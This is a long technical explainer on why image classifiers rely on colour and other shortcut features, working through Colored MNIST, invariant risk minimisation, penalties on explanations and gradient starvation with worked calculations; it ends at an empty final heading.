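# Why image classifiers rely on colour and other superficial features, and when hand-added rules correct them

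## Best-fit classification, shortcuts and hand-added rules

An image classifier, or recognizer, is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or dog, or benign mole or melanoma. Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled and adjust the program until its answers match the labels, without ever describing to it what a cat looks like. This generally works very well, but the program may match the labels by using colour, background or surface texture instead of the object in the picture. It then fails when the object appears without its usual colour, background or texture. Researchers have tried to repair such failures by adding rules by hand, some of which help and some of which do harm.

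### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant (the offset) to get the score for one class. Each class has its own weights, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

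Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give an example with a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the offset is 3.2, so its score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" scores 60.75 (the slides print 61.95 because they leave out the offset), so the classifier picks "dog".

Colour can affect the score at this first step. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a copy of notes from a Stanford computer vision course, gives the example of a ship classifier with positive weights on the blue values, because ships float on water. Blue at the sides of a picture therefore raises the score for "ship", since the classifier does not distinguish the water from the ship.

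Now think of every possible picture as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Somewhere in that space the scores for "dog" and "cat" tie, and a small step to either side changes the answer. The surface where this happens is the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offsets $b$ it is the set of pictures $x$ for which

$$(w_{dog} - w_{cat})\cdot x + (b_{dog} - b_{cat}) = 0,$$

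which is a flat cut through the space, the geometric view that Krishna (2025) teaches in a University of Washington lecture. A deep neural network passes the numbers through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and its boundary can therefore bend. Either way, the answer depends only on which side of the boundary a picture falls.

### What best-fit training asks for

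The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. To improve them, engineers choose a loss function, a number that is larger when the answer is worse. The most common choice for classification, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when a confident mistake leaves it at only 0.01. An optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

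The whole procedure aims at one quantity:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training picture, $y_i$ its label, $N$ the number of pictures, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters (weights and offsets) $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The formula means choosing the parameters with the smallest average error on the training examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, and a plainer name is "best-fit training". Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, treated it as one of two principles for estimating a function from data.

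The formula contains only pictures, labels and a penalty for mismatch. It has no symbols for ears, fur, outline or grass, so any features that lower the average penalty by the same amount count equally. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its training data consists of images and labels, with no information about what defines either kind of bird.

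### Core features, shortcuts and distribution shift

A core feature is a property that defines the class in the intended task, such as the shape of a digit or the body of a cow. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. Grass is the standard example, since most photographs of cows show a pasture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) also uses the word for the decision rule that relies on such a property.

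According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, shortcuts have two origins. Some come from correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how the pictures were collected, as when one photographer signs all his waterbird pictures, or when coloured patches appear beside benign skin lesions but not malignant ones. Collecting more pictures from the same sources removes neither kind.

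Statistics alone cannot separate core features from shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation between a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ by the condition $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. If half of all photographs contain a cow but nine in ten photographs of grass do, grass meets the condition. Horns and udders also meet it, even though they are parts of the cow. Which features are core depends on the task, which a person has to specify. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird's beak would be the distraction.

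Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the images the classifier is later given. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. The images change, but the relation between image and label stays the same, because a cartoon cat is still a cat. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A classifier that relies on outlines has a much better chance of classifying the cartoons correctly than one that relies on the texture of fur.

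### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Engineers normally shuffle their labelled pictures, train on most of them and hold back the rest as a test set. A good test score rules out memorising but not a shortcut, because shuffling leaves the same shortcut in both sets. Suppose 99 of every 100 photographs in a collection show either a cow on grass or neither cow nor grass. A program that detects only grass will score about 99%, so a perfect cow recognizer can beat it by only one percentage point. In general, the accuracies of two classifiers on a given source cannot differ by more than the share of pictures on which their answers differ. If the pattern has no exceptions, the two programs will score the same on any test set from that source, however large.

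Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules solve the original task. A classifier could use the shape, the location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the original layout gives all of these rules the same score. In *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the same work in The Gradient, the researchers remark that there is no reason to expect a network to rely on shape, though people take it for granted that it will.

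Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was odd because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, they could no longer do it. As long as each colour has its own smell, correct turns alone can't show which of the two a rat is using. The story is an anecdote, passed on by Nicholas Rawlins in a personal communication, and isn't evidence about neural networks, but the same logic applies to them.

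Training may not find the core feature even when that feature is enough to classify the images well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations. Sometimes the shortcut carries information that the core features lack, so the best-fitting classifier has to use it. Often, though, the core features suffice, many different classifiers tie for the best score, and training returns an arbitrary one of them. The researchers repeated the same training with trivial changes, such as a new random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights). Scores on held-back data barely changed, but performance on specially designed stress tests varied from run to run in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The choice among tied classifiers is not always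 random, because training tends to favour features that are easy to fit.

A different test can detect shortcuts that a blind test misses. One can score each kind of picture separately, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, collect pictures from a new source, or change one thing in a picture and see whether the answer changes. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, plant a shortcut in the training images and then test on one set that contains it and one that does not. Geirhos and colleagues argue that such a test needs a clear right answer, which rules out pictures of white noise because they differ from the training set but have no correct label.

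These problems have not been solved since 2020. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still describes test sets that often share the training data's correlations and so overstate how well a classifier will generalise. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) lists 124 spurious correlations for large models that handle both pictures and text. In one example, the model takes a person carrying ski poles on a walk to be skiing. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that identifying the specific shortcut remains difficult unless somebody has labelled the suspect attribute in each picture.

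### Where a rule can enter

A hand-added rule is any constraint that a person specifies beyond the labels, such as "the background does not matter". This rule settles whether the background matters, which the examples leave open. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) describes such knowledge as a second source of information, independent of the data, and identifies four places where it can enter: the training data, the loss, the architecture and the output.

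One way to add the rule that colour should not affect the label is to change the training data. For example, a clothing shop that wants to sort photographs of shirts from photographs of trousers can add copies of every picture in other colours, keeping the labels the same. Colour then no longer predicts the label, so using it does not improve the fit. This changes the examples but not the training formula. The rule holds only to the extent that the copies cover the colours in the photographs customers will send.

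A rule in the loss adds a second penalty to the first. In slightly simplified form, training now minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, k\big(f_\theta, x_i\big)\Big],$$

where $k$ measures how badly the classifier breaks the rule on picture $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the price. A farmer might draw an outline around each cow. The outline is a mask, a marking of the pixels that an expert considers relevant or irrelevant. An attribution map, a heat map that estimates how much each pixel influenced a prediction, shows whether the grass outside the outline affected the answer, and $k$ grows when it did. With $\lambda$ near zero the rule is decoration. With a very large $\lambda$ the classifier may obey the rule and stop recognising cows.

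The architecture, the fixed plan of the program's computations, can make a rule impossible to break. A scanner that reads printed text can turn every page to grey before the first layer, so the paper's tint cannot change the result. This is called an invariance, which means that the output stays the same when a stated property, here hue, changes. The invariance holds exactly, but it also discards colour when colour would have helped. Some rules built into the architecture are so familiar that people often overlook them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

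A rule can check the recognizer's output. For example, a car park's software can reject any number-plate reading that does not fit the national format of letters and digits. This does not improve the recognizer, and a wrong reading in the right format still passes.

Whether a hand-added rule lowers accuracy depends on the distinction that D'Amour and colleagues draw. If many classifiers score equally well, a rule can pick a sound one without lowering ordinary accuracy. But if the shortcut carries information that the other features don't, a rule against it has to lower the score on data from the original source, even if the rule is right.

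### Counting successes

The choice of score therefore matters a good deal. The invented counts below describe two cow recognizers tested on the same 1,000 photographs. One comes from plain best-fit training, and the other has an added rule against using the background.

| Photographs | Number | Correct, best-fit | Correct, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 441 (98%) | 396 (88%) |
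| Cow on sand | 50 | 15 (30%) | 42 (84%) |
| No cow, grass | 50 | 20 (40%) | 41 (82%) |
| No cow, sand | 450 | 441 (98%) | 405 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 917 (91.7%) | 884 (88.4%) |

Sensitivity is the share of pictures with cows that the classifier identifies. The best-fit version identifies 456 of 500, or 91.2%. Specificity is the share of pictures without cows that it correctly labels as having none, here 461 of 500, or 92.2%. Doctors prefer this pair to plain accuracy because a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. Both figures look good, but neither shows how the classifier did in the two middle rows.

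Worst-group accuracy can reveal shortcuts. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for every combination of label and suspect attribute, and report the accuracy of the group where the classifier does worst. That accuracy is 30% without the rule and 82% with it. Someone has to identify the suspect attributes, such as sand and grass, beforehand, so the measure doesn't test for shortcuts that nobody suspects.

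AUC, short for "area under the curve", is calculated from a classifier's scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off between yes and no. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two cow pictures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.6 and 0.1, the cow picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still have a high AUC. A program that gave every grass picture one score and every sand picture a lower one would reach an AUC of 0.90 on these thousand photographs, with ties counted as half, even though it would rank every cow on sand below every empty pasture.

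If the recognizers are used at a coastal farm where half the pictures of each class show sand, and each keeps its accuracy within every row, the best-fit version's overall accuracy drops from 91.7% to 66.5%. The version with the rule drops from 88.4% to 86%. The rule therefore lowers accuracy by 3.3 points on the old photographs and raises it by 19.5 points on the new ones.

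## Coloured digits: when colour is the best predictor in the training data

The cow counts above are invented, but researchers can also build a real collection of pictures and decide how well each feature predicts the label. Colored MNIST, now a standard example, is based on MNIST, a widely used set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured the digits red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. Because they chose every percentage themselves, one can calculate what best-fit training will do and how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is forbidden to use colour.

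### Making the data set

Pictures of the digits 0 to 4 start with the label 0, and pictures of 5 to 9 with the label 1. Arjovsky and colleagues then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so about one in four pictures of a 3 ends up with the label 1. Finally, they colour each picture according to its label after the flips, not its digit. Pictures labelled 1 are red and pictures labelled 0 are green, except in a fixed share of pictures where the researchers swap the two colours.

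Colour matches the label in 90% of the pictures in one training set and 80% in the other; the remaining pictures have their colours swapped. In the test set, colour matches the label in only 10% of the pictures, so most of those labelled 1 are green.

The experiment depends on the flipped labels, because they limit a classifier that reads every digit correctly to 75% accuracy. Only colour offers a way to do better on new pictures from the same source. If no labels were flipped, that classifier would never make a mistake, and using colour could not improve on it.

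### Why the best fit follows colour

If the two training sets are equally large, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average. The flips and the colour swaps are independent of each other, so the share of pictures in each combination is a simple product. For 10,000 pictures, the expected counts are:

| What agrees with the label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 | 750 |
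| Colour only | 2,125 | 250 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Neither | 375 | 2,250 |

Shape and colour predict different labels in the two middle rows. In training, colour predicts the correct label for 2,125 of those 3,250 pictures, or 65%, so a classifier makes the fewest errors by following colour in all of them.

Log-odds give the same answer and show how the classifier weighs the two features. A feature's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between its chance of being right and its chance of being wrong. For shape this is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$, and for colour it is $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. The log-odds of independent pieces of evidence can be added. For a red 7, both features favour label 1, and the total of 2.83 corresponds to a probability of 94%. For a red 3 they conflict, and the difference of 0.64 corresponds to a 65% probability that colour is right.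 Because colour has the larger log-odds, the classifier always predicts the label that colour favours, and shape only affects its confidence.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and find the same behaviour. Their best-fit predictor follows colour and is wrong on 90% of the test cases. Its squared loss on those test cases is 0.985, about twice the 0.5 that a predictor would get by never favouring either label.

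Real networks score close to the calculated accuracies. In ten runs by Arjovsky and colleagues, a small network with best-fit training averaged 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any rule based only on colour and the class of the digit can be expected to reach, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. The test accuracy is above the 10% expected from colour alone. Following shape in about one in nine of the images where shape and colour conflict would be enough to explain the difference. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a later and larger comparison, reports 10.0% on the reversed colours, which is the accuracy expected from a classifier that always follows colour.

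### The break-even point

Suppose that colour agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the pictures the classifier will meet in use. A classifier that follows colour then has accuracy $q$. One that ignores colour and reads the digits perfectly has accuracy 0.75, whatever $q$ is. The gain from discarding colour is

$$0.75 - q,$$

which is positive only when colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. On pictures like the training sets, with $q = 0.85$, discarding colour loses 10 points. On the test set, with $q = 0.10$, it gains 65.

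Future pictures may also be a mixture, in which a share $m$ has the reversed colours and the rest resemble the training sets. The colour follower's accuracy is then $0.85(1-m) + 0.10m$, which equals 0.75 when $m = 2/15$, or about 13%. If the expected share is smaller than that, leaving colour in is the better choice, at least for plain accuracy.

The break-even point is slightly lower, at about 70%, when measured by cross-entropy instead of accuracy. The best-fit classifier still uses shape to adjust its confidence, which limits the increase in loss when colour becomes less reliable. Its expected loss is 0.35 in training and 1.38 on the reversed colours, compared with 0.56 on both for a classifier that uses shape alone. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports losses of 0.36 and 1.44 for networks with best-fit training, and 0.57 and 0.58 for the reference classifier.

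Ignoring colour is safe for somebody who doesn't know $q$, but it isn't the best choice for every $q$. In the test set, colour is still a very good predictor, but the link between colour and label is the reverse of the one in training. A person who knew this could answer the opposite of what the colour suggests and be right 90% of the time, but nobody could learn about the reversal from the training pictures.

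### Taking the colour out

The simplest hand-added rule is to turn the pictures grey again. Arjovsky and colleagues trained the same kind of network on grey digits, and its accuracy was 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set, about two points below the 75% ceiling. No other method they tried had test accuracy as high.

This rule only works if somebody already knows that colour is the shortcut and can remove it without removing anything else. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) uses a variant in which the shortcut is a bright patch in the upper left corner. The digits stay grey, and a quarter of the labels are flipped as before. Turning these pictures grey would change nothing, so somebody would have to know about the patch to write a rule that removes it.

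Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used the grey network only for comparison. They wanted a method that learns by itself which feature to ignore.

### The invariance penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues call their approach invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It keeps data from different sources separate, treats each source as an environment, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another. Pasture predicts cows in both countries, but not equally well, whereas a cow's shape has the same relation to the label in both. Shuffling the photographs together, as is usually done, erases this difference.

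In its ideal form, IRM splits the classifier into a part that extracts features and a part that turns features into an answer, and requires the second part to be the best possible one in every environment at once. This is very hard to compute. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the requirement with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^{e}(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^{2} \Big]$$

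Here $e$ runs over the training environments, $\Phi$ is the whole classifier, and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its average loss in environment $e$. The number $w$ multiplies all of the classifier's scores and is fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how quickly the loss in that environment would change if $w$ changed slightly. It is zero if the scores are the right size for the environment. As before, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

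The penalty detects reliance on colour because the ideal log-odds score for colour differs between the two training sets. It is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the set where colour is right 90% of the time and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the other. A classifier that used only colour would give it a score of 1.73, which suits the average of the two sets. Reaching the ideal scores would require multiplying 1.73 by 1.27 in the first set and by 0.80 in the second, so the gradient is not zero in either. For shape, the ideal score is 1.10 in both sets, so the penalty is zero.

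However, the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be large. For the best-fit classifier, which uses both features, the squared gradients add up to only about 0.0067, while switching to shape alone raises the summed loss by about 0.42. The shape classifier therefore has a lower total of loss and penalty than the best-fit one only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 62. With a smaller $\lambda$, the penalty is too weak to stop the classifier from using colour.

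With the penalty, the network of Arjovsky and colleagues averaged 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on the reversed colours. That was more than 16 points lower in training than without the penalty, but almost 50 points higher on the reversed colours. It was still six points less accurate on the test set than the grey network, which couldn't rely on colour because its images had none.

The experimenter doesn't have to know that colour is the shortcut, but the training data must come divided into environments where the shortcut differs in strength. Splitting one big collection at random doesn't help, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because both halves will have the same correlations. The relation between the core feature and the label must also stay the same across environments, which nobody can confirm for environments not yet seen. Finally, the experimenter has to choose $\lambda$.

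### Choosing the strength of the penalty

That last choice turned out to be a serious problem, and two of the four people who proposed the penalty were the ones to show it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test bench for methods that are supposed to work on data from new sources. They compared nine methods on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks in total. For each method they tried 20 random settings of the adjustable values, such as $\lambda$, and picked the best setting in three different ways. On the reversed colours, the accuracies were:

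| Pictures used to pick the settings | Best-fit training | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back pictures from the training sets | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training set held out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Pictures with the reversed test colours | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The penalty worked only when its setting was chosen using pictures with reversed colours. This follows from the break-even calculation. Colour is still right 85% of the time on held-back pictures from the training sets, so a network that ignores colour scores about ten points lower than one that uses it. An engineer who picks the setting with the best score will therefore reject the one that works when the colours are reversed. Holding out a whole training set doesn't help much either, because colour agrees with the label in both training sets.

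Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a way of choosing its settings is incomplete. They do not consider the table's last row a fair benchmark, because it uses the test distribution. Across all seven collections, no method beat best-fit training's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing. I would not read this as proof that the penalty is useless, because the 65.2% shows that the 20 settings included a good one, although it was hard to find.

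Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 23.1% accuracy (±10.7 points) for the invariance penalty on the reversed colours, with settings chosen by holding out one training set at a time, so the result depends heavily on the run. Best-fit training again gets 10.0%. MBDG, which uses a learned model to recolour the digits, beats every baseline in the same comparison by nearly thirty points. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), saved versions of a network with about the same error on the training sources differ widely in their error on the reversed colours, so scores from the training sources remain a poor guide to which version to keep.

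### What the penalty can miss

Other critics objected to the formula itself. The penalty checks only one multiplier per environment, which is a much weaker condition than the ideal version of IRM. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-bit example. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both training sets, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The classifier that satisfies the penalty still uses colour. It is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict, and these errors cancel out within each training set, so the gradient is zero.

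When colour then reverses to 10%, this classifier has a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for best-fit training and 0.18 for the ideal version of IRM, so the added rule is worse than no rule. Shape is the stronger feature in this example, so all three classifiers give the same yes-or-no answers with the same accuracy, and differ only in confidence. On the original Colored MNIST percentages, however, Kamath and colleagues find that the simplified condition does lead to the shape classifier.

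A classifier can also satisfy the penalty by giving every picture a 50:50 answer, because its scores are then zero and multiplying them by any number leaves them unchanged. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, networks trained with the standard penalty had a loss of 0.69 in both training and test. This is $\ln 2$, the loss of a constant 50:50 guess, so the networks were invariant but had learned nothing. Enforcing the same condition with a different optimisation method lowered the training loss to 0.62 but left the test loss at 0.69.

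*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many training environments IRM needs. The analysis assumes that each image mixes stable features with features whose relation to the label varies between environments, and that each feature is normally distributed around a value set by the label. If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the ideal classifier when there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on the varying features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one. Colored MNIST is an easy case by this measure because it has one varying feature, colour, and two training environments. A collection of photographs may have hundreds of varying features but come from only three or four sources.

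Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their theorem for the linear case also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the model. They called this requirement pessimistic, since two environments had been enough in their experiments, and left the non-linear case open.

For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is always a classifier that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost ideally on the training environments, but acts like the best-fit classifier on environments far enough away. When the correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. A low penalised loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work in new environments. Training won't necessarily find this classifier, and the 66.9% and 65.2% on coloured digits show that it sometimes finds a better one.

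### Giving the method different information

Several newer methods require different information from the experimenter. *GRIT* (2025) uses 256 pairs of pictures, each showing the same digit once in red and once in green with the same label. The pairs show directly that colour should not matter, so the method has less to infer from differences between environments. However, the experimenter must know that colour is a problem and be able to produce the pairs, which is easy for digits but much harder for, say, a cow with and without its pasture.

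*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) presents the training pictures as one sequence, in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. The network has to learn features that hide this change from a detector of distribution shift. Its internal representations of red and green versions of a digit end up almost identical. Over the whole sequence, colour is no longer a better predictor than shape, since each is right 75% of the time. Networks can still rely on colour in such cases because of how they learn.

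All of these methods assume that colour should be removed. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) tests that assumption with two versions of a task based on odd and even digits. Colour only correlates with the label in the first version, but in the second it directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments. The proposed method models the environments explicitly, and it avoids relying too much on colour in the first version while keeping the useful part of it in the second. Converting the images to greyscale would remove colour from both versions and so lose useful information in the second.

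### A rule against isolated pixels

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) train a network under the rule that isolated pixels should carry no importance, which needs no environments. The rule relies on the fact that a single pixel can show a digit's colour but not its shape, which exists only in the relations between pixels.

To apply the rule, they need to know how much each pixel contributes to the network's answer. They use contextual decomposition, a technique that follows a chosen group of pixels through the layers of the network and splits the final score into a part due to that group, $\beta$, and a part due to everything else. In slightly simplified form, the added penalty is

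$$\lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in S_i} \big|\beta_j(x_i)\big|,$$

where $S_i$ is a sample of single pixels from picture $x_i$. They sample the pixels from places where digits usually have ink, because checking every pixel of every picture would take too long. The penalty is one use of a broader method for correcting a network's explanations, which they also apply to skin lesions.

Their coloured digits differ from those of Arjovsky and colleagues, so the accuracies are not comparable. There are ten classes instead of two, so random guessing scores 10%. Each digit has its own colour in training, and the test set inverts the colours. No labels are flipped, so shape predicts the training labels perfectly, as does colour. A classifier could therefore ignore colour without losing accuracy, even on data with the training colours.

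The ordinary network still relied on colour and got 0.2% on the test set. With the rule against isolated pixels, it averaged 31.0% over thirty runs, and accuracy rose as the penalty got stronger. Two older penalties on explanations did not help. Penalising the network's gradients left accuracy at 0.2%. Expected Gradients reached 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every picture.

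The rule improves accuracy, but 31% is still a poor score for reading digits. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the pictures to one colour channel would solve the task easily, and say they chose the task to measure how much a network depends on colour. The score may be low partly because the rule forbids the network from using individual red pixels but allows it to use groups of neighbouring red pixels, which reveal the colour just as well.

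A second test in the same paper shows that the problem is much easier when the shortcut and the digit occupy different pixels. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch in a random corner indicates the class. The ordinary network gets 60.1% on the test set, and all three penalties raise this to between 97% and 99%. An expert can mark a corner as irrelevant without covering any of the digit, but no mask can remove the colour and keep the shape, because both are in the same pixels.

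## Two-feature toy problems: why colour can win when shape predicts better

On the ten-colour digits, Rieger and colleagues' network relied on colour although shape predicted every training label just as well. The log-odds calculation for the red and green digits doesn't explain this, because colour predicted those labels better than shape did. Something in the way networks learn must also favour colour. Researchers study this effect with toy problems that have only a few features, the simplest of which can be solved by hand.

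### Two numbers per picture

Suppose a program reduces each picture to one number for shape and one for colour. Pictures in one class have shape 1 and colour 3, and pictures in the other have shape −1 and colour −3. Either number alone identifies the class. A linear classifier multiplies shape by a weight $w_s$ and colour by a weight $w_c$, adds the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the sum.

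Many pairs of weights classify every picture correctly, so the choice between them depends on the training procedure. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, start from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues (2018). When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training picture. To find that boundary, one looks for the shortest weights that still give every picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

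$$\min\; w_s^2 + w_c^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_s + 3w_c \ge 1.$$

The solution is $w_s = 0.1$ and $w_c = 0.3$. For a picture with shape 1 and colour 3, shape contributes 0.1 to the score and colour contributes 0.9, for a total of 1. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.316$. The margin is 1 divided by this length, or about 3.16.

If we reverse the colours, a picture with shape 1 and colour −3 gets a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is on the wrong side. All the other pictures are misclassified too. A hand-added rule that forces the colour weight to zero prevents this. The shape weight then has to be 1, and the classifier is right on every picture whatever its colour. Training accuracy stays at 100%, but the margin shrinks from 3.16 to 1, so a smaller random disturbance of the two numbers can change the answer.

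The larger size of the colour values counts twice. If the weights start at zero, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, so the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight. It then multiplies a value that is three times as large, which makes colour's contribution nine times that of shape. The same calculation for other colour values gives:

| Colour values | Shape's part of the score | Colour's part | Result when colours reverse |
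|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | All correct |
| ±1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| ±3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | All wrong |
| ±10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | All wrong |

Colour predicts the class equally well in all four rows. Only the scale of the colour values differs, and that may be an arbitrary choice made in encoding the pictures. Dividing the colour values by six before training would turn the third row into the first, so rescaling a feature can also be a hand-added rule.

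### Gradient starvation

The table shows that shape contributes less when the colour values are larger, even though shape itself hasn't changed. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) study this effect in neural networks in *Gradient Starvation*. With cross-entropy loss, a training picture's influence on the next step is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This difference is about 0.5 at the start. Once the score for the correct class reaches 4, the probability is 98.2% and the difference is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. In the example with colour values of ±3, colour supplies 3.6 of those 4 points, so the network has learned very little about shape by the time the pictures almost stop influencing the weights.

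Their own toy data consists of points on a plane in two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shift the points slightly, so that a straight line just fits between the classes. The network now uses only the horizontal position. Its training loss is close to zero, but the boundary passes very near the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), do not restore the curved boundary.

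For the mathematical version, Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature as a direction in which the network can change its scores, and give each feature a strength. They prove that if two features overlap in the training pictures and one is stronger, making it stronger still reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one:

$$\frac{d z_2^{*}}{d s_1^2} < 0,$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^{*}$ is the response to the weaker one after training. The proof covers two classes, two features and very wide networks, which behave almost like linear classifiers.

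Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict all the moves in the book by following the arrows. They consider this a problem only because it removes any incentive to learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed to learn it. They also point out that starvation can protect the network from overfitting by making it ignore weak features, as long as the strong feature remains reliable.

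Their remedy is to penalise large scores instead of large weights:

$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, f_\theta(x_i)^2\Big].$$

The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so the pictures continue to influence training. Nobody has to identify the shortcut or divide the pictures into environments. On the red and green digits of Colored MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy with reversed colours from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 67.1% for the invariance penalty. But the researchers chose the settings using the reversed test pictures, which they acknowledge is not possible in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same weakness in the invariance penalty.

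Starvation also can't fully explain that result. On those training sets, even a network that had learned both features perfectly would classify by colour, the better predictor. The penalty must have reduced colour's influence below what the training data justify, and training accuracy did fall, from 91.1% to 70.0%. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network's predictions had full confidence, while the penalised network's had less, so shape could outweigh colour when the digit was visible.

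### Wide margins and memorised exceptions

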